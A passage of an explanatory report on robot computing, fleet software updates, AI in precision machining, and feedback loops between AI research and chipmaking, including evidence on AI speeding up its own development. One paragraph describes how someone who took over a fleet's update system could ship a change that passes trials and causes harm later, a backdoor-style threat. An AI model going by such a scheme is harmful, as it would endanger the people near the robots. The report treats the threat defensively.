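| Nearby server, 5G | 28 ms | 1 |
| Nearby server, 4G | 73 ms | 3 |
| Fast cloud, wired connection | 23 ms | 1 |
| Slow cloud, 4G | 273 ms | 13 |

Batches keep the robot moving during a delay, but its movements are still based on an old image. If a cup starts to slip just after the camera takes a picture, the robot continues with a plan made for a cup that was still secure. In Agouzoul's simulations of a robot arm, a model that didn't correct for delay succeeded about 61% of the time without delay and 10% to 12% of the time with a delay of 20 movements. With an added small network that corrected each movement using the newest image, it succeeded about 58% of the time at that same delay.

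Such a network is small enough to run on the robot, so the work could be divided between the robot and the cloud. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a design in which a large model in the cloud interprets the instruction and a slightly old image. A smaller part on the robot combines the result with the current image to choose the movement, and never waits for the cloud.

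Balance and contact allow even less delay. A robot has to shift its weight at once when someone pushes it, and a hand closing on an egg has to stop before the shell cracks. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, note that this fast control layer runs hundreds of times a second, leaving a few milliseconds per correction, and can't tolerate the irregular delays of a wireless link. Planning needs an update only a few times a second, so it can move to a data centre.

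Companies differ in how much computing they do on the robot and how much they do remotely. The humanoid maker Figure does it all on board, which Figure's *Helix* says makes its model ready for commercial use. Physical Intelligence does both. Chiam and colleagues describe its π0.7 model as running on a single processor off the robot, while the cloud provider Modal (2026) says Physical Intelligence normally attaches a processor to each robot and uses remote computing for robots without one, which adds 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay. Google DeepMind offers a separate on-board model for places without a reliable connection.

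Power is the main reason to move computing off the robot. According to Chiam and colleagues, a current Nvidia data-centre processor draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, and a humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours. The processor alone would drain the battery in about an hour and a half. A Jetson Thor uses at most 130 watts but has at most about a tenth of the computing power. That is far too little for DreamZero, an Nvidia model that predicts video of the next few moments and needs two data-centre processors to run fast enough for a robot.

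Robots can also share a remote processor. A processor serving one robot typically sits idle more than 80% of the time and could serve roughly five to ten if they took turns, according to *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Chiam and colleagues tested a faster version of DreamZero and found that one newer processor could serve seven robots. They estimate that about seven robots must share a processor before sharing uses a smaller amount of advanced silicon than putting a chip in each robot, so the saving is small for a model that needs this much computation.

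A robot that does one narrow job may need only a small model, which can run on board so that the robot's owner doesn't have to depend on a network. On-board computing is also easier to debug.

### How an update can cause a jump

Better hardware spreads only as fast as factories can build it, but software can reach machines already in use. If 100,000 robots are at work and a factory makes 20,000 more each year, a new hand that fits only new robots will take five years to reach 100,000 machines. If a job requires only a new model, all the existing robots could learn it in a day. A model with five billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about 13 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second, and robots that compute remotely don't need to download it.

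The update immediately adds as many robots able to do the job as the factory would make in five years. The size of this discontinuity depends on how many years of production the installed fleet represents. If the factory instead made 100,000 robots a year, the same update would add only one year's worth.

Cloud computing can suddenly expand the range of tasks robots can do, but this doesn't necessarily increase how much they produce. If a robot that folds boxes learns to pack phones, it has to stop folding boxes to do so, unless it was idle. The new skill also can't push anything past a tipping point by itself unless it lets robots take over a step in making robots.

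### What holds a shared fleet back

The same joint command moves a long arm further than a short one, so robots with different bodies can't simply exchange recordings. Parada calls transferring skills between bodies "incredibly difficult", and her team's on-board model still needs some new examples for each body. Even robots of the same design differ slightly in calibration. In the earlier stage of Yu and colleagues' training, in which people corrected the robots, learning from a single robot could make the model perform worse on other robots than it had before.

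Bandwidth limits how much data a fleet can send. During phone-packing attempts, each robot produced 1.58 gigabytes of data about every four minutes, or roughly 53 megabits a second. The laboratory had a dedicated link of 30 gigabits a second, enough for over 500 such robots. Home robots would often have to send only selected clips, and a poor selection could leave out the rare failures that make pooling data worthwhile.

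When a connection fails, a robot that computes remotely has to detect that replies are late and switch to a simple local controller. That may prevent an accident, but the work stops, and a data-centre outage could stop every robot the centre serves. A fault in a single robot does much less harm. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time to faults because the other robots kept working.

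A shared model also spreads mistakes. Suppose an update makes a packing robot break one item in 1,000. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each packing 165 items an hour for 16 hours, would break 2,640 items on the first day. Trying the update on ten robots first would delay the full release by a day, but the maker would discover the problem after about 26 breakages. A fault that occurs once in a million items would probably not show up in that trial, but would occur two or three times a day across the fleet.

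Intruders are harder to guard against, because someone who gained control of the update system could write a change that behaves normally during the trial and causes harm later. Makers can reduce the damage by keeping speed and force limits in a separate controller that updates can't alter.

Finally, owners may refuse to share their robots' recordings. Factory recordings can reveal unreleased products and working methods, and sharing them would benefit competitors with the same brand of robot. Home recordings show how people live, though some people will share them in exchange for a service. Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 the start-up Shift offered free apartment cleaning in New York in exchange for video from its cleaners' caps. A company protecting a new product may want far more in return.

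### The trigger: skills that work at other sites

This link would take effect once a skill learned at one site worked at most others without local retraining. If engineers no longer had to prepare each site, each new robot would add experience with little extra labour. That experience would improve the shared model, making robots worth buying at more sites. This loop would reach its tipping point when robots earned enough to fund its further growth without investor subsidies.

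To measure this, a maker could train a skill at one site and send it to 50 others with the same kind of robot but different layouts, lighting and suppliers. Nobody would collect data or adjust the model at the new sites. The maker would then count the sites where the success rate stayed within one percentage point of the original, and the trigger would be more than half of the 50.

As of December 2026, published results cover only parts of this test. Yu and colleagues showed that skills transfer to other robots of the same model, but they used the same five prepared tasks. Physical Intelligence has come closer to testing robots at new sites. In April 2025, its π0.5 model could clean a kitchen or bedroom that was not in its training data. π0.7 later followed instructions in six unfamiliar rooms, which are too few to estimate the share of sites where it would work.

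## How precision manufacturing works and what AI changes in it

Robots of the same design differ slightly because no machine makes two parts exactly the same size. How much they differ depends largely on the machine tools that cut the robots' gears, shafts and bearing seats. Machine tools are also made of precise parts, so any gain in precision can be used to make better machine tools.

### Accuracy, repeatability and tolerance

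Accuracy is how close a machine comes to the intended size, and repeatability is how closely its results agree with one another. Suppose a lathe should cut shafts 20 millimetres across, and five shafts in a row measure between 20.019 and 20.021. The lathe is inaccurate by 0.02 millimetres but repeats to within 0.002. A machinist can correct the error by setting the lathe to cut 0.02 millimetres smaller. If the shafts came out anywhere between 19.98 and 20.02, no single adjustment would correct them all.

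A part's design sets its tolerances, which vary enormously between kinds of work. *Impact of AI-assisted Computer-Aided Manufacturing Interfaces on Engineering Students’ CNC Programming Skills* (Lesser and Ghazinejad, 2026) describes a milling course at the University of California, San Diego, in which most dimensions had tolerances of 0.05 to 0.13 millimetres either way, which is ordinary for machined parts. The teeth of a high-grade gear, such as those in a robot's reducers, can deviate by only a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Optical surfaces can be finer still. *Pixel Based Absolute Topography Test for Three Flats* (Parks, Shao and Evans, 1998) reports measurements of surfaces 150 millimetres across that were flat to within 25 nanometres, 2,000 times finer than the 0.05-millimetre tolerance in the milling course.

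Errors add up when parts sit end to end. Ten parts with a tolerance of 0.01 millimetres each can be out by 0.1 millimetres in total if all ten are at the same limit. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, since parts that are too long partly cancel parts that are too short. The likely limit then grows with the square root of the number of parts:

√10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03 millimetres.

The square root applies only to errors that vary at random around the intended size. If one worn cutter makes all ten parts 0.005 millimetres too long, the stack is 0.05 millimetres too long before any random error is added. Finding and removing shared errors can therefore improve an assembly's accuracy more than reducing random ones.

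### How rough tools make accurate ones

Donmez points out in *A General Methodology for Machine Tool Accuracy Enhancement* that errors in a machine tool's motion pass one-to-one into the part it cuts. A machine that copied its own parts without correcting them would pass on its errors and add new ones, so each generation would be less accurate than the last. Engineers avoid this by measuring and correcting the errors, and some of the best measurement methods need no reference more accurate than the object being measured.

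The oldest of these produces a flat surface from three rough iron plates. A worker spreads coloured paste on one plate, rubs a second against it and scrapes down the high spots where the colour transfers. Two plates are not enough. As the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains, a domed plate and a hollow one can fit together perfectly. Adding a third plate exposes the curve. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane at matching points. Where one plate rises, a plate that fits it must dip by the same amount, so if every pair fits, then

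*a* = −*b*, *a* = −*c* and *b* = −*c*.

The first two equations give *b* = *c*, and the third then requires both to be zero. (The worker also has to give the plates a quarter-turn between fittings, because three plates with the same twist would otherwise fit one another.)

The English toolmaker Henry Maudslay used such plates from about 1800. His surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and those of his former employee Joseph Whitworth were a hundred times flatter, according to the Linda Hall Library. Toolmakers could check straight edges against a flat plate, then use those edges to make straighter slides for lathes. Lathes with straighter slides cut more accurate parts. Opticians still compare flat surfaces in threes, using light instead of paste.

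Modern machine tools add correction by software. An engineer measures how far each axis strays at each position, and the controller then shifts its commands to compensate:

corrected command = intended position − predicted error.

If a slide sent to 300 millimetres stops at 300.012, the controller corrects for the error by sending it to 299.988 instead. This removes only the part of the error that repeats. If the slide repeats to within 0.002 millimetres, correction cuts its error about sixfold, and the machine can make a more accurate slide than its own for another machine. Smith, in *Quantifying machine error motions*, says builders make a machine as accurate as is economical and correct the remaining geometric errors in software.

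Heat is harder to correct because its effects change during the day. A metre of steel grows by about 0.012 millimetres for each degree of warming. *Modeling of thermal errors for dual-spindle turning-milling compound machine tools* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that heat causes 40% to 70% of machine tools' total error. Software was correcting for heat long before the current AI boom. In 1994, NIST tested a computer model on a machine that cut car pistons and estimated that the model could reduce the variation in their size by as much as 80%. The machine also no longer had to idle for an hour to warm up. Any gain from AI therefore has to be measured against what conventional software can already correct.

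### From a design to a finished part

A part starts as a design file, a three-dimensional computer model with notes on its material, threads and tolerances. A programmer then plans the tool path, the list of movements the cutter will follow. The programmer chooses the cutters, their speeds, the order of the cuts and which sides of the metal block to cut from. Early language models did this work poorly. GPT-4 could write correct machine code only for simple operations such as drilling, according to *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025).

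Results were much better by November 2026. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system that divides planning between a language model and ordinary geometry software. A neural network first identifies features such as holes and pockets. The geometry software works out which sides a cutter can reach and drafts a standard plan, and the language model revises the choice of operations, tools and speeds. The software then calculates every movement, simulates the cut and returns any errors to the model, which gets up to three attempts. The test used 100 designs from a public library and measured the share of each part's surface that was within 0.1 millimetres of the design.

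| Planner | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| Small language model writing its own code | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing its own code | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own code | 94.3% |
| MillBill's geometry software alone | 97.0% |
| Full MillBill system | 97.4% |

The full system uses the same small model, but on its own the model did worse than leaving the block uncut, so the geometry software accounts for most of the full system's performance. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at a disadvantage because they had a budget of $2 a part and no simulator feedback. Even so, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than the full system at a stricter limit of 0.05 millimetres, with 90.2% against 89.3%.

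These percentages are shares of surface area, so a part with 97.4% of its surface in tolerance is still scrap if the cutter has gouged a bearing seat. The simulation also left out clamping, vibration, tool wear and cutter bending.

Commercial software already saves programming time in workshops. CAM Assist, from the British company CloudNC, generates tool paths inside a programmer's usual software. One workshop cut the time to program each variation of a part from 45–60 minutes to 5–10, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Automating Part Programming Cuts the Time to Engaging Work*, and users in an early trial saved an average of 68 minutes per part. GrayMatter Robotics' *The Ultimate Aerospace Supplier Trends 2026* (2026), which is sales material, advertises larger gains for robots that sand and polish, with programming time falling from weeks to under five minutes and output up to 12 times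 that of skilled manual workers. The output figure is a best case, and a customer would need to know the average.

People still have to check the AI's plans. Lesser and Ghazinejad trained one group of students with CAM Assist and another with conventional methods, then gave both groups tool paths containing about 26 mistakes. The CAM Assist students found an average of 7 and the others 4.5, perhaps because their training had included correcting the AI. But the CAM Assist students also proposed six harmful changes, while the other group proposed one. No student found more than half the mistakes, and few noticed when a feature was missing.

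**Fixturing** means clamping the block so that it doesn't move or change shape. If a vice squeezes a thin wall while the machine cuts it flat, the wall springs back when the vice opens and is no longer flat. Robots can load a block into a fixture the same way each time, but someone has to design the fixture. Aaron Bin Wang, an engineer interviewed in WFTV's *Automation and AI drive precision manufacturing forward*, says "a robot does not make a part more accurate by itself". It makes the process repeatable, while accuracy comes from the fixture, the measurements and the design of the whole cell.

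AI has produced some of its best physical results in **cutting**. Pan, Lv and Bai (2026), in *Adaptive error compensation in CNC turning*, trained a correction system on readings of temperature, cutting force, tool wear and the part's current error. The system used reinforcement learning to choose each correction, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best settings, to tune the learning. On a real lathe cutting aerospace titanium, the average error was 2.6 micrometres. Pan and colleagues put the system's effectiveness at 86.3%, which implies an error of about 19 micrometres without correction. The lathe's own repeatability was only ±2 micrometres, so software could remove little of the remaining error. Accuracy got worse when cutting conditions went more than 30% outside the training range or the material was very different from those used in training.

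A worn cutting tool removes less metal and can suddenly break. Wear also changes the motor's load and the machine's vibration, which sensors can detect. Datanomix (2026) sells software that uses these signals to warn of a problem before it ruins a part. The company says the software is running in customers' factories, but its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

**3D printing** adds material in layers instead of cutting it away. It needs few special fixtures and can form internal channels that no cutter could reach. But metal shrinks as it cools, which warps the part, and the layers leave a rough surface. Manufacturers often print the overall shape and then machine the surfaces that must fit other parts. AI can plan the layers or check camera images for defects as they form, but a printed gear housing would still need accurate machining for its bearing seats.

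**Inspection** compares the finished part with the design, using a probe that touches chosen points or a laser that scans the whole surface. One of the best student parts in San Diego had about 75% of its surface within 0.037 millimetres of the design, and only 0.5% was off by more than 0.15 millimetres. Scanning can find an error but not its cause. An oversized blade could result from a worn cutter, a bending workpiece or a machine that strayed from its path, and each needs a different correction.

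In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to separate these causes in scans of 16 titanium rotor blades. The agents combined the scans with simulations of the machine's path and the cutting forces, then proposed corrections for a person to approve. The team estimated the effect of the corrections with a digital twin, a computer model of a particular machine or process that engineers update with measurements of the real one. In the model, the error fell from roughly 0.25 to 0.025 millimetres over most of the blade. The team did not cut new blades to confirm this.

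A digital twin can also improve real parts. *XGBoost-Based Digital Twin Model for Predicting Trajectory Errors* describes one for a machining platform that moves on six adjustable legs. It predicted path errors to within micrometres, and machine measurements confirmed that the corrected parts were closer to the design. The twin made its corrections before cutting began, so it could handle errors that repeat but not a sudden slip or a hard spot in the metal.

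### What machinists know

Machinists respond to such surprises partly by feel and hearing. An experienced one can recognise a worn tool by its sound and adjust the cut before the part goes out of tolerance. Programmers also take years to develop an instinct for the right strategy and feed rate, according to Siemens' *How AI is Changing the Future of CAM Programming*. Little of this knowledge is written down, so a language model can't learn most of it from text.

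AI may not need some of a machinist's intuition. A microphone can record the sound of a worn cutter, and software with enough labelled recordings could learn to recognise it. Pan and colleagues' system corrected a lathe without any such intuition. The harder problem is that knowledge gained on one machine may not apply to the next. Hoang and colleagues note that even small changes in the machine, tool, material or fixture can invalidate settings that used to work, which forces engineers back to trial and error. AI can help most where a workshop repeats similar jobs and records the results. An unfamiliar thin-walled part in a new alloy is much harder, because there may be no spare metal to practise on.

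### Why set-up cost matters

Programming, fixtures and trial cuts cost about the same whether the workshop then makes one part or a thousand. The average cost of a part is therefore

average cost = unit cost + set-up cost / batch size,

where the unit cost covers the material and machine time for each part. The table gives the amount that set-up adds to each part.

| Batch size | Set-up cost of $5,000 | Set-up cost of $50 |
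|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $50 |
| 10 | $500 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.50 | Half a cent |

Cutting the set-up cost from $5,000 to $50 saves $495 per part in a run of ten, but only about 50 cents per part in a run of 10,000. Cheaper set-up therefore does little for mass production, but it could make prototypes, spare parts and specialised factory machinery much cheaper, since companies build much of that machinery in small numbers. For example, a robot maker could test ten versions of a gearbox housing for about the price of one.

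Faster programming alone won't bring the cost of set-up down to $50. At $100 an hour, the 68 minutes that CAM Assist saved are worth about $113. The rest of a $5,000 set-up might be a custom fixture, special cutters, spoiled material and hours of testing. FANUC America's *FANUC Launches 5-Axis Integrated Technology Initiative to Enhance Complex Part Production* (2026) describes how manufacturers often test a program on one machine and then adjust it for that machine, so moving the job to another machine means repeating some of the work.

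### A model of where factories would go

If small batches became cheap, companies might build small factories near their customers instead of a few huge ones. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, a working paper from March 2026, argue that this could happen abruptly. They rate robots from 0 to 1 on four abilities: dexterity, adapting to new tasks, reliability, and combining touch with vision. Their smallest profitable batch is

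(facility + equipment + switching + labour costs) / (price − unit cost).

More adaptable robots lower the cost of switching between products, and more dexterous and reliable ones lower the cost of labour. Once the smallest profitable batch falls below the demand of a single city, local production becomes cheaper. In the model, wages also matter less in choosing a site as robots improve, until being close to customers matters more than wages. A factory with no workers could be built wherever there were energy and materials, and dry places with stable temperatures would suit the machines best.

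The formula also shows that small local factories need cheap equipment as well as low switching costs. Suppose a product sells for $10 more than its unit cost. If switching costs fall from $5,000 to $50, the factory can recover them by selling five units instead of 500. But if the factory and its equipment cost $10 million, it would still have to sell a million units to recover that money, however adaptable its robots were.

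The evidence in the paper is mostly descriptive. Fang and colleagues cite industry figures that people do 50 to 55 of the 70 to 80 steps in assembling a smartphone, and say that changing the production line for each new phone takes four to eight weeks. In their model, electronics factories relocate once robots' dexterity rises from 0.70 to about 0.92 and their adaptability from 0.30 to about 0.70, which they expect in five to eight years. They call these thresholds order-of-magnitude estimates and leave testing them to future work. All three authors have ties to the company LeTau Robotics.

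Their reliability score also has two incompatible meanings. They define it as the chance of getting through a whole shift without human help, but then treat 0.99 as one failure in every 100 operations. At that rate, a robot that performed 1,000 operations a shift would complete only about one shift in 23,000 without failing. The model also doesn't show that the change would be abrupt. A single company's best location can change suddenly from one country to another, but companies have different costs and existing factories, so they could move at different times over many years.

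### The trigger: right first time without a machinist

The trigger for this link would be a system that makes parts from new designs to tolerance on the first attempt, with no human machinist. It would remove most of the set-up labour and the need for spare metal to practise on. Factories could also use machine tools to make parts for other machine tools without waiting for a scarce specialist, so each existing machine could help produce more new ones.

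To test this, an outside group could choose 300 new designs in several metals, with ordinary tolerances. The system would get the design files, standard blocks and a stock of cutters. It would have to plan the work, make or choose the fixtures, load the machine and cut each part once. Independent inspectors would measure every dimension that has a tolerance, and a part would pass only if all of them were within tolerance. Experienced machinists would make the same parts under the same rule, and the trigger would be met if the system's pass rate was at least as high as theirs.

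As of December 2026, the published results cover separate parts of this test. The 97.4% in *MillBill* is for simulated surfaces, and Pan and colleagues' 2.6 micrometres is for turning one metal on a real lathe. The result that comes closest to covering the whole route is in electronics. *JARVIS* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a circuit board, then built and tested it in 2 hours and 39 minutes. A person approved the plan in one sentence and stood by the emergency stop, but did nothing else during the 42 steps. When the control that positioned the circuit stopped responding, the agent found that the circuit was within 0.2 millimetres of its target and carried on. That was accurate enough for the board, but every part in the San Diego course would have failed with an error of 0.2 millimetres.

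## How AI and chipmaking speed each other up

An error of 0.2 millimetres may not matter on a circuit board, but it is about ten thousand times the width of the smallest wires in an advanced processor. If AI helps engineers design better processors or factories make more of them, the next AI models will have more computing power and can help design and make the next generation of processors. AI can also improve its own software without new hardware.

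### Three loops with different delays

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought separate these possibilities into three feedback loops. For each loop they give what they call a very rough estimate of the chance that it could make AI progress accelerate by itself if AI did all the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
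|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and ways of using a model | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Months to change the factories, then many months to make enough chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

The delays matter because each improvement must be in use before the next can build on it. Suppose each circuit of a loop makes AI 20% better. A three-month circuit would double AI's performance in a year, a one-year circuit would raise it by 20%, and a three-year circuit would raise it by about 6% a year. To keep up with the three-month loop, the three-year loop would have to make AI nine times better on each circuit.

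Delays also vary within a loop. A factory can often start making a new chip design within weeks, but a better lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with light, has to be built and installed first. Making the new chips in large numbers then takes more time. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many chips as already existed.

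They also expect software to speed up first because AI companies can record their own researchers' work and use it as training data, whereas chip engineers learn much of their craft from one another and need physical experiments to test their ideas. Chip production comes last because it also needs robots that can do construction, mining and factory work.

A short delay doesn't guarantee acceleration, because good ideas may get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. If AI did all the research, and the amount it did rose in step with efficiency, then

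next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate for *r* of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If one doubling took 12 months, the next would take about 11 months at 1.2, 7 months at 3.6 and 34 months at 0.4. The range includes both a runaway loop and one that quickly slows down. Returns have been higher for hardware, with about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and returns should fall as chips approach physical limits.

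### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence on the software loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true rate could be 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

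METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

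Individual employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported much larger gains, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast, since researchers still have to wait for experiments and agree on what to try next. Anthropic mostly uses AI to assist its researchers, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

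Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

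The acceleration might also have a cause other than the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research. But reasoning models explain METR's result less well, because METR's comparison period already included the first of them.

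Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, since they favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run long research projects alone. It is weaker evidence against the speed-up METR found, because an assistant limited to short tasks may still save researchers a lot of time.

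### Better algorithms or more computing power?

Better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This would make the software loop less dependent on the supply of chips than if most progress came from bigger computers. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including reinforcement learning after the initial training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter there notes that the largest models may have used more. A hundred thousand processors, each doing 400 trillion calculations a second, would do 10^26 calculations in about a month.

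Kaplan also compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the losses for several OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
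| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher because they had more reinforcement learning. The table therefore shows that the training method matters a great deal. It doesn't show that computing power matters little, because reinforcement learning needs computing power too.

Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, because they test each idea by training models. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

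Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If computing power stopped growing, the larger gain would never appear, so past progress may overstate what software could do alone. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, when computing power has changed little. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

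### From layout to finished chip

A chip starts as a description of its circuits. In the layout stage, engineers decide where the parts go and how wires connect them. Lithography then projects the pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, and etching removes material to leave the pattern. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers, tests the chips, and packages the working ones with their memory and electrical connections. AI has contributed to several of these stages, but there are fewer public measurements of its effect on the physical ones.

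An early claim about chip layout led to a long dispute. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that reinforcement learning could arrange a chip's main blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that older optimisation software often did better. Google replied that they had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used too little computing power. In 2024 it named the system AlphaChip and said it had used the system's layouts in several generations of its own AI processors. This shows that the layouts work, but not that they are better than the best conventional ones.

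Later results cover more of the design work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a simpler arithmetic circuit, which Google's engineers put into the design of a future AI processor. It also made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This completed the software loop, since Gemini helped speed up its own training, but the gain was small. In October 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's models had shrunk parts of a chip it was designing with Broadcom. He thought human designers could have found the same changes with perhaps another month of work.

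In lithography, light spreads around small shapes and blurs them, so engineers distort the pattern in advance so that it prints correctly. Calculating the distortions for a whole chip takes enormous computing power. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its software had made this work 20 times faster at Samsung. Most of that gain comes from running the calculation on the kind of processor used for AI, rather than from an AI model. The pattern is ready sooner, but the lithography machine still prints wafers at the same speed.

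**Etching** uses electrically charged gas to cut holes and trenches into the wafer. Engineers adjust pressure, power, temperature and gas flows until the shape is right, and each trial costs money. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research compared people with algorithms at tuning a simulated etching process. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. When an engineer did the rough tuning and an algorithm took over near the end, the cost fell by about half. Algorithms that started from scratch usually failed to beat the engineer, because they wasted trials on settings an expert would have ruled out.

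**Yield** is the share of chips that work. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects,

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area).

A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of such chips would work. Halving the defects would raise the yield to 67%, so the same factory would produce about 50% more good chips. Software can help by comparing flaws on the wafer with records from each machine to find the step that caused them. Manufacturers usually keep their yields secret, so outsiders can't easily measure AI's contribution.

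**Packaging** can delay finished processors. AI chips need fast memory mounted very close to the processor, and in 2023 and 2024 factories didn't have enough capacity for this work. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC added capacity in response. AI can help place components so that they don't overheat, and it can inspect the connections, but manufacturers still need enough production lines.

Building a new chip factory takes much longer than designing a new chip. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a study of chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, found that they took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late 2024. The most advanced chips also require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML sold 44 in 2024, and installing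 one of the newest type takes around six months.

### Would chips hold back rapid growth?

These building times are central to a disagreement about Damon Binder's May 2026 analysis of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Some commenters doubted that the world could double advanced chip output every year with current technology, even with much more money, because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. One suggested that the limit might appear only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital such an economy would need, and that the industry could make up for long building times by starting more factories at once.

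The cost of starting early depends on how long factories take to build. If output has to double every year and a factory takes *L* years to build, companies must always have a backlog of 2^*L* − 1 times their existing capacity under construction. The backlog is three times existing capacity for a two-year factory and seven times for a three-year one. If advanced chip factories made up 1% of the economy's capital, the seven-fold backlog would tie up at most another 7%, which supports Binder. If they made up 10%, it would tie up as much as 70%. If suppliers first needed two years to enlarge the factories that make lithography machines, the three-year lead time would become five years and the backlog would grow to 31 times existing capacity.

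Binder's case also depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. He uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second. At his prices, the servers and data centre for one robot working around the clock would cost about $14,000, compared with $30,000 for its body. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. At the high end, computing would cost $1.4 million per robot, and chips would no longer be a small part of the total cost.

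Recent growth doesn't settle the dispute. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about a thousandfold in the little more than four years since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. But the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch existing factories to AI chips. After the switch, further growth has to come from better chips and new factories.

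Neither side has the evidence it most needs. The commenters can cite slow construction in the past, but no case in which companies with almost unlimited money and labour expanded as fast as physically possible. Binder acknowledges that he hasn't studied the chip bottleneck in detail and that it may not be visible in his economic data, which group chipmaking into a larger sector. He would need separate figures for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Older kinds of chip might ease the bottleneck. One commenter pointed out that factories for these chips should be easier to build in large numbers because they don't need extreme ultraviolet machines, though the chips use more electricity for the same work.

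### The trigger: faster from design to volume production

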